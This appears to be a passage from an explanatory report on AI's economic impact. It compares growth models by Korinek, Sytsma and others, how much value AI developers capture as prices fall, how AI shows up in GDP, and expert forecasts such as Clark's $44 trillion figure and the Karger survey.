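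The table gives the main inputs and results for the start of 2030. Without AI, the economy in the model grows 2% a year, unemployment is 3.8%, and workers receive 60% of all income.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
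| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
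| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because gains in other occupations roughly cancel the losses in cognitive ones. Capital owners' income is 81% higher than it would have been without AI, so practically the whole gain in GDP goes to them. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would restore the lost income of cognitive workers and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They doubt such a transfer would happen by itself.

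The 15.4% growth is the temporary kind of rapid growth that Erdil and Besiroglu describe, because it comes from automating nearly half of cognitive work within a few years. The model can't produce a self-sustaining explosion in growth, partly because it has no robots and limits the feedback from research.

The results for workers depend partly on an assumption that has little to do with AI, namely how quickly the economy can add capital such as data centres. If adding capital is harder than the paper assumes, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher. If investors supply any amount of capital at the usual return, the wage is 30% higher than without AI.

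The other assumption is how quickly cognitive wages adjust. If they adjust immediately, cognitive workers earn 42% less, but only 2.6% of them are unemployed. If they hardly adjust at all, wages are slightly higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers have no job. The paper's unemployment figure of nearly one in five lies between the two because the paper assumes that half of the gap closes each year, a compromise given the mixed evidence on wages.

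Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do by 2030 and ran their answers through the model. The median result was an 8.6% rise in GDP, close to the substantial scenario. The result reflects what people expect, but it isn't evidence about AI. For example, about 30% of respondents thought AI would save no time on tasks that suit it.

Even in the extreme scenario, AI does only 30% of all work tasks, but the published equations also work for larger shares. Suppose AI takes over all of today's cognitive work, creates no new tasks for people, and does each task at the extreme scenario's 45% of the human cost. If capital has time to adjust fully and everyone who loses a job finds non-cognitive work, output per worker rises to about four times its level without AI, and wages to 2.4 times. If the AI costs nothing to run, both rise about sevenfold. On these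 assumptions, even free AI for all cognitive work falls short of Russell's tenfold rise, and the rest would have to come from robots or new ideas.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for RAND, compares two ways in which AI might develop. In "Tool World", AI only helps human researchers find ideas faster. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace any worker or researcher, and investors can create more of them by buying compute. The equation for output has the same form in both:

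Tool World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × *people*)^0.65

Agent World: *Y* = *K*^0.35 × (*A* × (*people* + *ω* × *AI agents*))^0.65

*Y* is output, *K* is ordinary capital, *A* is technology, and *ω* is the number of people whose work one agent can do, from 1 to 10. Compute gets 15% cheaper every year, so a dollar buys about 26 times as much in 2045 as in 2025. Since nobody knows most of the other inputs, Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

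| 2025 to 2045 | No further AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |

Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, but the median difference is 2.6 points, because a few runs with enormous growth pull up the averages. Sytsma reports that Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045. With the median difference in growth, it would be only about 1.7 times as large. In 2% of the runs, Agent World ends up smaller because compute is scarce and the agents aren't very productive.

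The model's assumptions favor Agent World on both sides of the comparison. AI tools in Tool World speed up research but don't help anyone do other work, so the model leaves out the savings that Acemoglu and others estimate. After twenty years, Tool World's economy is only 3% larger than it would be without AI. In Agent World, AI can do everything a person can, so there are no weak links, and the model assumes that AI is safe and that the transition costs nothing. Sytsma acknowledges that these are two extremes, and that faster growth in Agent World is unsurprising because only Tool World depends on the size of the human population.

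The result depends most on the share of GDP that investors spend on compute and the number of agents that a given amount of compute can run. Sytsma's range for the number of agents runs from one per 100 units of compute to one per 100,000. This thousandfold range reflects real ignorance, but it also makes the average growth rate depend on how he chose to draw values from it.

His research equation is also much more optimistic than Korinek and colleagues', although both papers cite the same 2020 study of research productivity. As he writes it, doubling research effort eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by about 3.5 instead of 1.27. This helps explain why growth takes off in runs where agents do more than 90% of the research. In those runs, Agent World's advantage exceeds 15 percentage points a year by 2045. Agents that do 10% to 50% of the research make little difference.

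Sytsma uses the model to estimate that the benefits of Tool World, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for the lost growth, depending on how much people dislike risk. Russell's $13,500 trillion was 180 times one year's world output. Both figures are present values of AI that can replace people, but Sytsma assumes the agents arrive gradually and stops counting in 2045, while Russell assumes output is ten times higher from the first year onward, forever.

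## How much of the value would appear as developers' revenue, or in GDP at all?

Russell's and Sytsma's figures are gains to the whole economy, and AI developers would collect only part of them. In the claims-processing example, where a rival arrived after three years, the developer kept about 5% of the total gain. Past innovators in the United States seem to have kept even less.

### Nordhaus's 2%

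In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely as lower prices. He counted only profit above a normal return on investment as the innovators' share.

Nobody records such profits separately, so Nordhaus inferred them from national data on productivity and profits outside farming. If innovators kept much of what they created, profits should rise noticeably along with productivity, and they hardly did. He concluded that innovators capture about 7% of a gain at first, and that imitators and newer inventions then erode this share by about 20% a year. For a gain that lasts for ever, a simplified version of the calculation is:

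*innovator's share* = 7% × *r* / (*r* + 20%)

At a discount rate *r* of 10%, the result is 2.3%, close to his own figure. An innovator that lost its advantage half as quickly would keep 3.5%. One that captured 30% at first and lost its advantage at the usual speed would keep 10%.

The 2.2% is an average over every kind of innovation, including many that nobody could patent or keep secret. It also depends on which profits are counted as normal, and the data end before the growth of today's large internet companies. A single AI developer's share could be much higher or lower.

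Nordhaus's 2.2% estimate is still a useful check on share prices. Damodaran calculated that Anthropic would need yearly profits of $360 billion to be worth $2 trillion. If Anthropic kept 2.2% of the value it created, it would have to create $16 trillion a year, more than an eighth of world output. If it kept 10%, it would have to create $3.6 trillion a year. These figures are somewhat too high, because part of the $360 billion would be an ordinary return on capital, which Nordhaus leaves out. But anyone who pays that price is expecting Anthropic to have an enormous effect on the economy, to keep an unusually large share of the value it creates, or some of both.

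### What falling prices do to revenue

Competition pushes prices towards cost, and the cost of AI is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's research on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. According to the full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), electricity, computing, batteries and DNA sequencing never became cheaper this quickly.

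Other estimates differ, partly because researchers choose different benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, while Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate a 16-fold fall in *Measuring the AI Economy*.

If the price of a task falls 13-fold in a year, customers have to buy 13 times as many tasks to keep revenue steady. For revenue to grow by 33% a year, the pace Anthropic needs to reach $1.2 trillion in a decade, customers would have to buy 17 times as many. Whether they would buy that many depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which usage rises when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity *ε*, a 13-fold fall in price multiplies revenue by 13^(*ε* − 1).

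| Elasticity | Usage after one year | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 times | −72% |
| 0.8 | 7.8 times | −40% |
| 1.0 | 13 times | none |
| 1.1 | 17 times | +29% |
| 1.5 | 47 times | +261% |

Raising the assumed price elasticity of demand from 1.0 to 1.1 changes the forecast from flat revenue to growth of 29% a year. No study measures elasticity that precisely, so a revenue forecast based on falling prices can easily be wrong by a large factor.

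The 13-fold fall applies to a fixed standard of work, but many customers use the savings to buy something better. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. Models as good as the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper, yet the average price customers paid per token (the fragment of text by which companies meter AI use) stayed roughly constant. The 2026 version, as quoted in the German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

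A developer can therefore protect its revenue by continually selling better models, but it can charge a high price for each one only briefly. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If usage of that level stayed constant and prices fell as fast as costs, nearly two thirds of the revenue it would ever earn would arrive in the first three months.

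Cheaper technology needn't hurt a developer's profits, since its costs fall along with its prices, but competition does. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds a break in the trend of token prices in May 2024 and interprets it as the point where competition replaced technology as the main cause of price cuts. But the statistical test that dates the break doesn't identify its cause, and Du also finds very rapid technical progress that year. Investors are also subsidizing some low prices, given the size of OpenAI's losses.

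### How buyers have responded so far

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from daily price differences between companies that run the same model. When one company cut its price by 10%, its usage rose by slightly more than 10%. Some of that increase presumably came from competitors' customers, so total demand probably rose by less. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, likewise describes overall demand as inelastic, although some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose.

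These results describe the short run. A company that sees a lower price today may need a year to redesign its work around AI, and daily data can't capture that. In Korinek and McKelvey's figures for 2025, American spending on computing for AI rose 2.4-fold while the price fell 16-fold, which would imply an elasticity of about 1.3. That is probably too high, because some of the new customers would have come even without the lower price, attracted by better models or by what their competitors were doing.

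Ramp, a corporate payments company, tracks what its American customers pay for AI. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the average price they paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Usage would have had to rise by 69% for spending to stay the same. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by late November usage had surged, but spending had slowed sharply. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest.

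The top 1% of spenders on Ramp account for about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses on the platform. These companies cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, but were still paying about $7,200 per employee per month. Firms surveyed by the Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee in the whole year. So the heaviest users may be approaching a limit while most firms have hardly started, and future revenue depends on how far other firms' spending rises toward that of the heaviest users.

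Despite the slowdown, Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the third quarter. But customers were switching to cheaper models as well as to more expensive ones. The share of usage on Ramp that went to frontier models fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September, as companies steered employees towards cheaper models by default. Better models had kept the average price steady in 2025 but no longer did in 2026.

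### What would let developers keep more

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers but expect strong pressure towards concentration, mainly because of economies of scale. Training a model costs the same however many people use it. A developer that spends $10 billion on a model and sells a billion tasks has to recover $10 on each, while a rival that spends the same but sells a tenth as many tasks has to recover $100. Since one general model can serve many industries, the leader can also spread its costs over more kinds of work. Korinek and Vipra worry that one or two firms could come to dominate the market, and that companies which own both the models and the computing infrastructure could shut out rivals.

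Scale is a formidable barrier to newcomers. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But scale has not yet protected existing developers from competition with each other. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and xAI, the developer of Grok, each had the largest share of usage on OpenRouter at some point, and the most popular model typically kept its position for only a few months. None of the ten leading models at the end of Demirer and colleagues' study had existed ten months earlier.

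A better product earns a higher price. In September, Ramp's customers paid Anthropic 90 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 48 cents, and Anthropic had charged nearly double OpenAI's price all year. How much a lead in quality is worth depends on the work. Programmers on OpenRouter mostly choose models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play are content with much weaker ones.

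Customers also tend to stay with one model. In any given month, more than half of the firms in Microsoft's cloud data used only one, and most of the others gave a single model over 90% of their work. They may be loyal to that model, or they may not think testing a second is worth the effort. The top models on OpenRouter change often, which suggests that its users can switch easily, but they chose a marketplace designed for switching. A bank that has spent a year connecting a model to its records and getting its regulator's approval would find it harder to switch.

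Developers may also be choosing to keep little of the value for now. They charge businesses per token, with no subscription or volume discount. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets this as putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. If customers come to depend on a model, its developer could add fixed fees and collect more of the value those customers get from it.

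Control of compute may matter most, and the leading developers rent much of theirs. Phillips reports that chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, squeezing developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about 59% of its revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Compute took 48% in the second quarter, though the two figures, which both include training, may not cover exactly the same costs. Nvidia's $120 billion profit in its last full financial year was larger than the yearly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI together. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's revenue per employee at about $14 million, but high revenue per employee is a poor guide to how much value a developer keeps, because so much of the money goes to chip suppliers.

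### Could models become interchangeable?

If several developers offer equally good models, they can undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of running a model. No developer then recovers the cost of training. This can't last, because investors would stop funding new models, and some developers would have to leave the market, merge or offer something different. AI might therefore not stay cheap even if models are interchangeable, and the market could become as concentrated as Korinek and Vipra fear.

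Roytburg argues that this is already happening, with tokens starting to resemble commodities like salt or wheat. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic announced cuts of its own. Open models, which anyone can download, add to the pressure on prices, although Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models still processed 80% of tokens on OpenRouter at about six times the price of open ones. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is overstated because the leading developers are cutting their own prices so quickly. But those price cuts benefit customers whichever company makes them, so a developer can fend off its rivals and still earn very little.

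For now, models are not fully interchangeable. New versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model mostly took customers from older versions of Sonnet, which suggests that buyers see differences between developers. But several models are good enough for routine work, so buyers choose among them on price. The more of the market such work makes up, the closer developers' share of the value will be to Nordhaus's 2%.

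### The value of free tools

Economists can estimate what free chatbots are worth to their users, which GDP leaves out, by asking people how much money they would accept to go without one for a month. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson report that American users of generative AI wanted an average of $98. With about 82 million users, that comes to:

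82 million × $98 × 12 ≈ $96 billion a year

Their own figure for 2024 is $97 billion. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year, or about 7% of the two figures combined. The companies' profits were an even smaller share, and OpenAI did not make a profit.

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so $97 billion is probably more than developers could have charged. The average can also depend heavily on a few people who name very large sums. But the survey doesn't measure what people gain when a business uses AI to make something better or cheaper, and the models of 2024 were far weaker than today's.

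Even at face value, $97 billion was only about 0.3% of US GDP. Brynjolfsson, Collis and three co-authors proposed a measure, GDP-B, that adds the benefits of new and free goods to ordinary GDP. They estimated that including Facebook would have raised yearly growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. Free services matter to the people who use them, but so far the benefits that GDP leaves out haven't been large enough to amount to an economic transformation.

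### AI that businesses buy, or use themselves

Statisticians calculate a firm's contribution to GDP by subtracting what it buys from other firms from what it sells. When the firm in the claims example pays $20,000 for AI, the developer's sales rise by $20,000 and the firm's contribution falls by the same amount, so the purchase cancels out. The same happens when one company's AI agent pays another company's agent for help. GDP rises only if the firm sells more, if statisticians record that its product became cheaper or better, or if the displaced worker produces something elsewhere.

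Work that AI does inside a company involves no sale. If a developer uses its current model to write code for the next one, national accounts can record the research as investment, but generally at cost. If AI completes a research project for $1 million that would otherwise have cost $10 million, recorded investment is $9 million lower, even though the company has learned just as much.

Korinek and McKelvey, whose paper the Bank of Canada published in June 2026 as staff research, tried to measure American AI as one industry, wherever the work takes place. Their best-known result is that its output grew by more than 2,000% a year. They reached it as follows:

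1. From data centres' electricity use and the chips installed in them, they estimated how many hours the chips worked, and multiplied by hourly rents. Spending on AI computing came to $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025.
2. They assumed that half of the computing ran models for users and half went to training and research. Hardly any data exist on the real split.
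3. For the first half, they tracked the cheapest model at each level of ability on OpenRouter. The price per token fell by 97% a year, but answers got 2.2 times longer, so the price of a comparable answer fell by 94%, or 16-fold. With 2.4 times the spending, output rose 39-fold.
4. For the second half, physical computing tripled and better algorithms made each unit almost three times as effective, so output rose nearly ninefold.
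5. The average of the two, weighted by spending, is a 24-fold rise in 2025, or growth of 2,271%.

The result depends on the method of averaging and on how fast prices fell. A Fisher index, which the paper uses elsewhere and which gives less weight to output whose price has fallen sharply, would show growth of about 1,750%. If prices fell only 5-fold to 10-fold a year, as *The Price of Progress* finds, the simple average would be 950% to 1,550%. On all of these estimates, AI output is growing far faster than spending, which rose by 142%.

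This output is not the same as value, though. Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", treating all the data centres and AI laboratories as an island that imports electricity and human labour. The island's GDP was $251 billion in 2025, or $31.2 trillion at 2023 prices, which is almost as much as the entire US economy produces. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, because people use it for minor tasks only now that it is so cheap.

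A demand curve gives a more sensible estimate of what users gain. With an elasticity of one, a 16-fold fall in price leaves the developer's revenue unchanged, but users gain the natural logarithm of 16, or about 2.8, times what they spend. Someone who spends $100 a year therefore gains about $277. Valuing the same purchases at the old price would put the gain at $1,500. The benefit to users is large compared with revenue, but much smaller than the growth in output suggests.

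Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP would have been up to 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if better benchmark scores had translated fully into economic value. They acknowledge that this may not happen, and they offer the numbers as an upper bound rather than an estimate of the error in official statistics. Statisticians had a similar worry about computer chips, whose improvement official figures understated for years, but later studies found the error too small to explain the slowdown in productivity growth.

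Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually differ from earlier technologies because it can replace labour. Better chips and free websites created value only through people, whose limited time kept the measurement errors small. AI that works without people has no such limit. Its price might also fall more slowly, because buyers would compare it with a human wage instead of last year's model. The growth that falling prices had hidden could then appear in GDP suddenly. Most rich countries depend on income and payroll taxes. A finance ministry that plans ten years ahead from today's national accounts would have little warning that wages were about to shrink as a share of income, and no reliable estimate of what a tax on AI could raise instead.

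## Why do the forecasts disagree, and how good have they been?

Finance ministries that get little warning from national accounts can also use forecasts of AI's effects. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the American public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the largest survey of this kind. The median forecast in every group was US growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030, close to the recent rate. Seven months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials that the US economy could reach $44 trillion by 2030, which would require much faster growth.

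### What the forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, worked with academic economists to run the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 121 experts (69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers), 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but answering took about eight hours, which may be why so few took part. Only two of the economists were in the survey's category of well-known names, such as Nobel prize winners.

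Respondents first estimated how likely each of three scenarios was to best match AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Respondents also forecast growth, productivity, employment and inequality, overall and for each scenario.

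The table shows median forecasts of yearly GDP growth. "AI experts" are the company employees and policy researchers together.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

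People quote different figures for the rapid scenario because they take them from different cells of the results table. The paper's abstract gives "around 4%", the median for economists and AI experts combined in the late 2040s. A shorter summary with the same title, by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026), uses the economists' 3.5%. Forecasts for the late 2040s are a better test of what people think AI can do than those for 2025 to 2029, because the rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030.

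Even the later forecasts are low for an economy in which machines outperform people at most tasks. In the economists' rapid forecast, AI overtakes people at most tasks by 2030, but Karger and colleagues calculate that GDP in 2050 is only 25% larger than in the economists' overall forecast. In the weak-link formula, with an elasticity of 0.5 and workers who don't move, fully automating 20% of tasks would produce the same gain.

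To explain this, the economists pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. But the survey displayed past growth rates prominently next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pulled answers towards the historical average. The economists were also far from certain, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s if progress is rapid.

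The institute also repeatedly surveys a panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026 it gave this panel a shorter version of the main survey. The panel's median economist put the chance of the rapid scenario at 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but still forecast overall growth of 2.5% up to 2030. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind.

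Later rounds show some change. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the same people nine months apart. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, with electricity at level 8, experts raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. In October, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported another of the institute's findings, that roughly four in five people in each group expected the world to change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. The article doesn't give the question's wording, which matters a great deal for interpreting this result.

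### Clark's $44 trillion

Clark gave his figure in Bangkok on October 17, 2026, at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings. It comes from the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which GDP is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI. According to 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), the economy without AI would reach $33.5 trillion in 2025 prices, and adding 32.4% gives about $44.4 trillion.

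News reports described this result in incompatible ways. The News International wrote in *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) that AI could "nearly double" US output, but a rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion is 47%, and it includes growth that would have happened without AI. 新智元 at one point presents 15.4% as the extra GDP, but 15.4% is the growth rate in the scenario's final year.

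We can compare Clark's figure with the survey by converting all the forecasts to GDP at the start of 2030. For the table, we assume five years of steady growth in each forecast and start from the same no-AI baseline.

| Forecast | Growth a year | US GDP at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 2.0% | $33.5 trillion |
| Anthropic's modest scenario | 2.3% | $34.1 trillion |
| Economists, overall | 2.5% | $34.3 trillion |
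| Economists, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | $35.7 trillion |
| Anthropic's substantial scenario | 3.6% | $36.3 trillion |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | 3.7% | $36.4 trillion |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid, one-in-ten high case | 6.5% | $41.6 trillion |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario (Clark) | 7.9% | $44.4 trillion |

Clark's number is above even the high case that AI experts gave for rapid progress. Reaching it would take growth of more than 10% a year from the middle of 2026, rather than 7.9%, because part of the five years had passed before he spoke. The survey's forecasts for rapid progress are close to Anthropic's middle scenario, so Clark differs from the economists mostly because he chose the most extreme of the three scenarios.

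Clark himself called the number "very outlandish." He defended it by pointing to AI's contributions to science, and argued that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions. But almost all of the gain in the model comes from AI taking over nearly half of existing cognitive work, not from faster research. AI's scientific results are evidence that its abilities are improving quickly, but they don't show that employers will hand over that much work within four years.

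### How units make the gaps look different

The 25-fold gap that AI Frontiers reports between Acemoglu and Korinek sets a ten-year total beside a yearly rate. Putting both on a yearly scale still compares productivity with GDP, so we can replace Acemoglu's 0.71% with his estimate that GDP would rise by 1% to 1.5% in total. Korinek's 18% includes the roughly 2% that the economy would grow anyway. After these corrections, there are two fair comparisons:

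| | Acemoglu | 18% growth for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extra GDP growth per year | 0.10 to 0.15 points | 16 points |
| GDP after ten years, compared with no AI | +1% to +1.5% | +330% |

The gap in growth rates is therefore between about 110-fold and 330-fold, depending on the row and on which of Acemoglu's figures we use. Because growth compounds, the gap in output levels is wider. But the 18% doesn't describe the next ten years, because it comes from a scenario in which full automation takes twenty years. Acemoglu's estimate covers the first decade of much more limited AI, so the two forecasts could both be right about the periods and technology they describe.

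AI Frontiers' "quadrillion-dollar disagreement" has a similar problem. We can reproduce the headline number by assuming US GDP grows 30% a year instead of 2% and adding up the yearly differences from 2026 to 2035. The difference in 2035 alone is about $290 trillion, less than a third of the headline number. The 30% comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, which covers the whole world and reaches that rate only towards the end of the period. Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

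Even careful comparisons can mix different measures of growth. Cunningham lists fourteen forecasts in a single column of extra yearly growth, with 1.5% for Goldman Sachs and 2.5% for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. Both forecasts start from about 1.5 points of extra productivity growth. The BIS figure is higher because the table uses its result for GDP, which includes the investment that follows from the productivity gain.

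Forecasts in dollars are also hard to compare when they use different years' prices. Karger and colleagues put the economists' overall forecast for US GDP in 2050 at $43.7 trillion, close to the $44.4 trillion Clark thinks possible in 2030. But their calculation starts from about $23.6 trillion in 2025, when GDP was about $31 trillion in that year's prices, so they must be using an earlier year's lower prices. In Clark's prices, the economists' forecast for 2050 is about $57 trillion, and GDP passes $44.4 trillion around 2040, or about 2036 if progress is rapid.

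### Is the disagreement about AI or about the economy?

Forecasters can disagree about growth because they expect AI to reach different levels of capability, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement is about capability. Karger and colleagues tested this with their survey and found that most of it is about effects.

They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers and pooled the results. Then they split the variance, which measures how spread out the pooled forecasts are, into its sources:

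| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 83.6% | 80.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Economists' disagreement about AI's effects is more than fifty times as large as their disagreement about its capability, and both are much smaller than each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about capability matters little because it barely changes the growth forecasts. An economist near the 25th percentile gives rapid progress a 7% chance, and one near the 75th gives it 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, their forecasts differ by only roughly 0.13 points as a result.

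The result therefore depends on the economists' belief that very capable AI would add only about one percentage point to growth. If they thought it would raise growth to 18%, the same disagreement about its likelihood would separate their forecasts by about two points. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters who expect growth of 6% and 8% after rapid progress. In that example, disagreement about AI's capability is more than three times as large as disagreement about its effects.

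The survey's measure of disagreement about effects also includes differences of opinion that have little to do with powerful AI. About two thirds of the 16.1% concerns growth if progress is slow or moderate, and must include ordinary disagreements about trade, immigration and ageing. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so two economists who disagree about which is more likely appear to disagree about economic effects. By a rough estimate, this accounts for 2 of the 16 percentage points. Respondents may also have imagined different things when they read the same description of rapid progress. None of these problems is large enough to reverse the result for economists.

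Cunningham could still be right about the published models he compared. GATE assumes AI that can eventually do every task, and Acemoglu assumes AI that profitably does under 5% of them, so much of their disagreement is about AI itself. Few survey respondents hold views as extreme as GATE's. The survey's main lesson is that better AI won't settle the argument by itself, because economists could watch AI reach the rapid scenario on schedule and still disagree about whether growth will be 3% or 5%.

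### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts from the previous two years with what happened. The forecasts include answers from the institute's panel, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress. The table adds a 2023 spending forecast by Goldman Sachs and a 2025 one by Bain.

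| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| US investment in AI may approach 1% of GDP by 2030 (Goldman Sachs) | Five companies' capital spending could reach 2.4% of US GDP in 2026 |
| Data-centre investment of $500 billion a year by 2030 (Bain) | The same five could spend more than $750 billion in 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
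| The largest AI company earns $38 billion, annualised, in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| AI scores 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030 (median panel expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |

All six forecasts were too low. Both spending forecasts were for 2030, and spending passed them years early, though the comparisons are loose because the five companies also build outside the United States and buy things other than AI equipment. The biggest cloud companies now plan to spend $500 billion more than in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026).

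Todd attributes the low forecasts to two mistakes, both of which he made. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 many people expected it to slow down again, so they forecast a pace between the old one and the new one. They also assumed test scores would rise by a constant amount, expecting a model that had gone from 2% to 4% in six months to reach 6% in the next six. But scores on a new test tend to follow an S-shaped curve, and near the bottom of it the next scores are closer to 8%, 16% and 32%.

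Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, despite having the best records on other subjects. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within six months took six to eighteen. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher and marks as wrong four of the five famous predictions it has settled. Three of those four had 2025 dates, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human. The fourth, Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, was wrong by years. Unlike the others, it concerned what would happen to a job and not only what AI could do.

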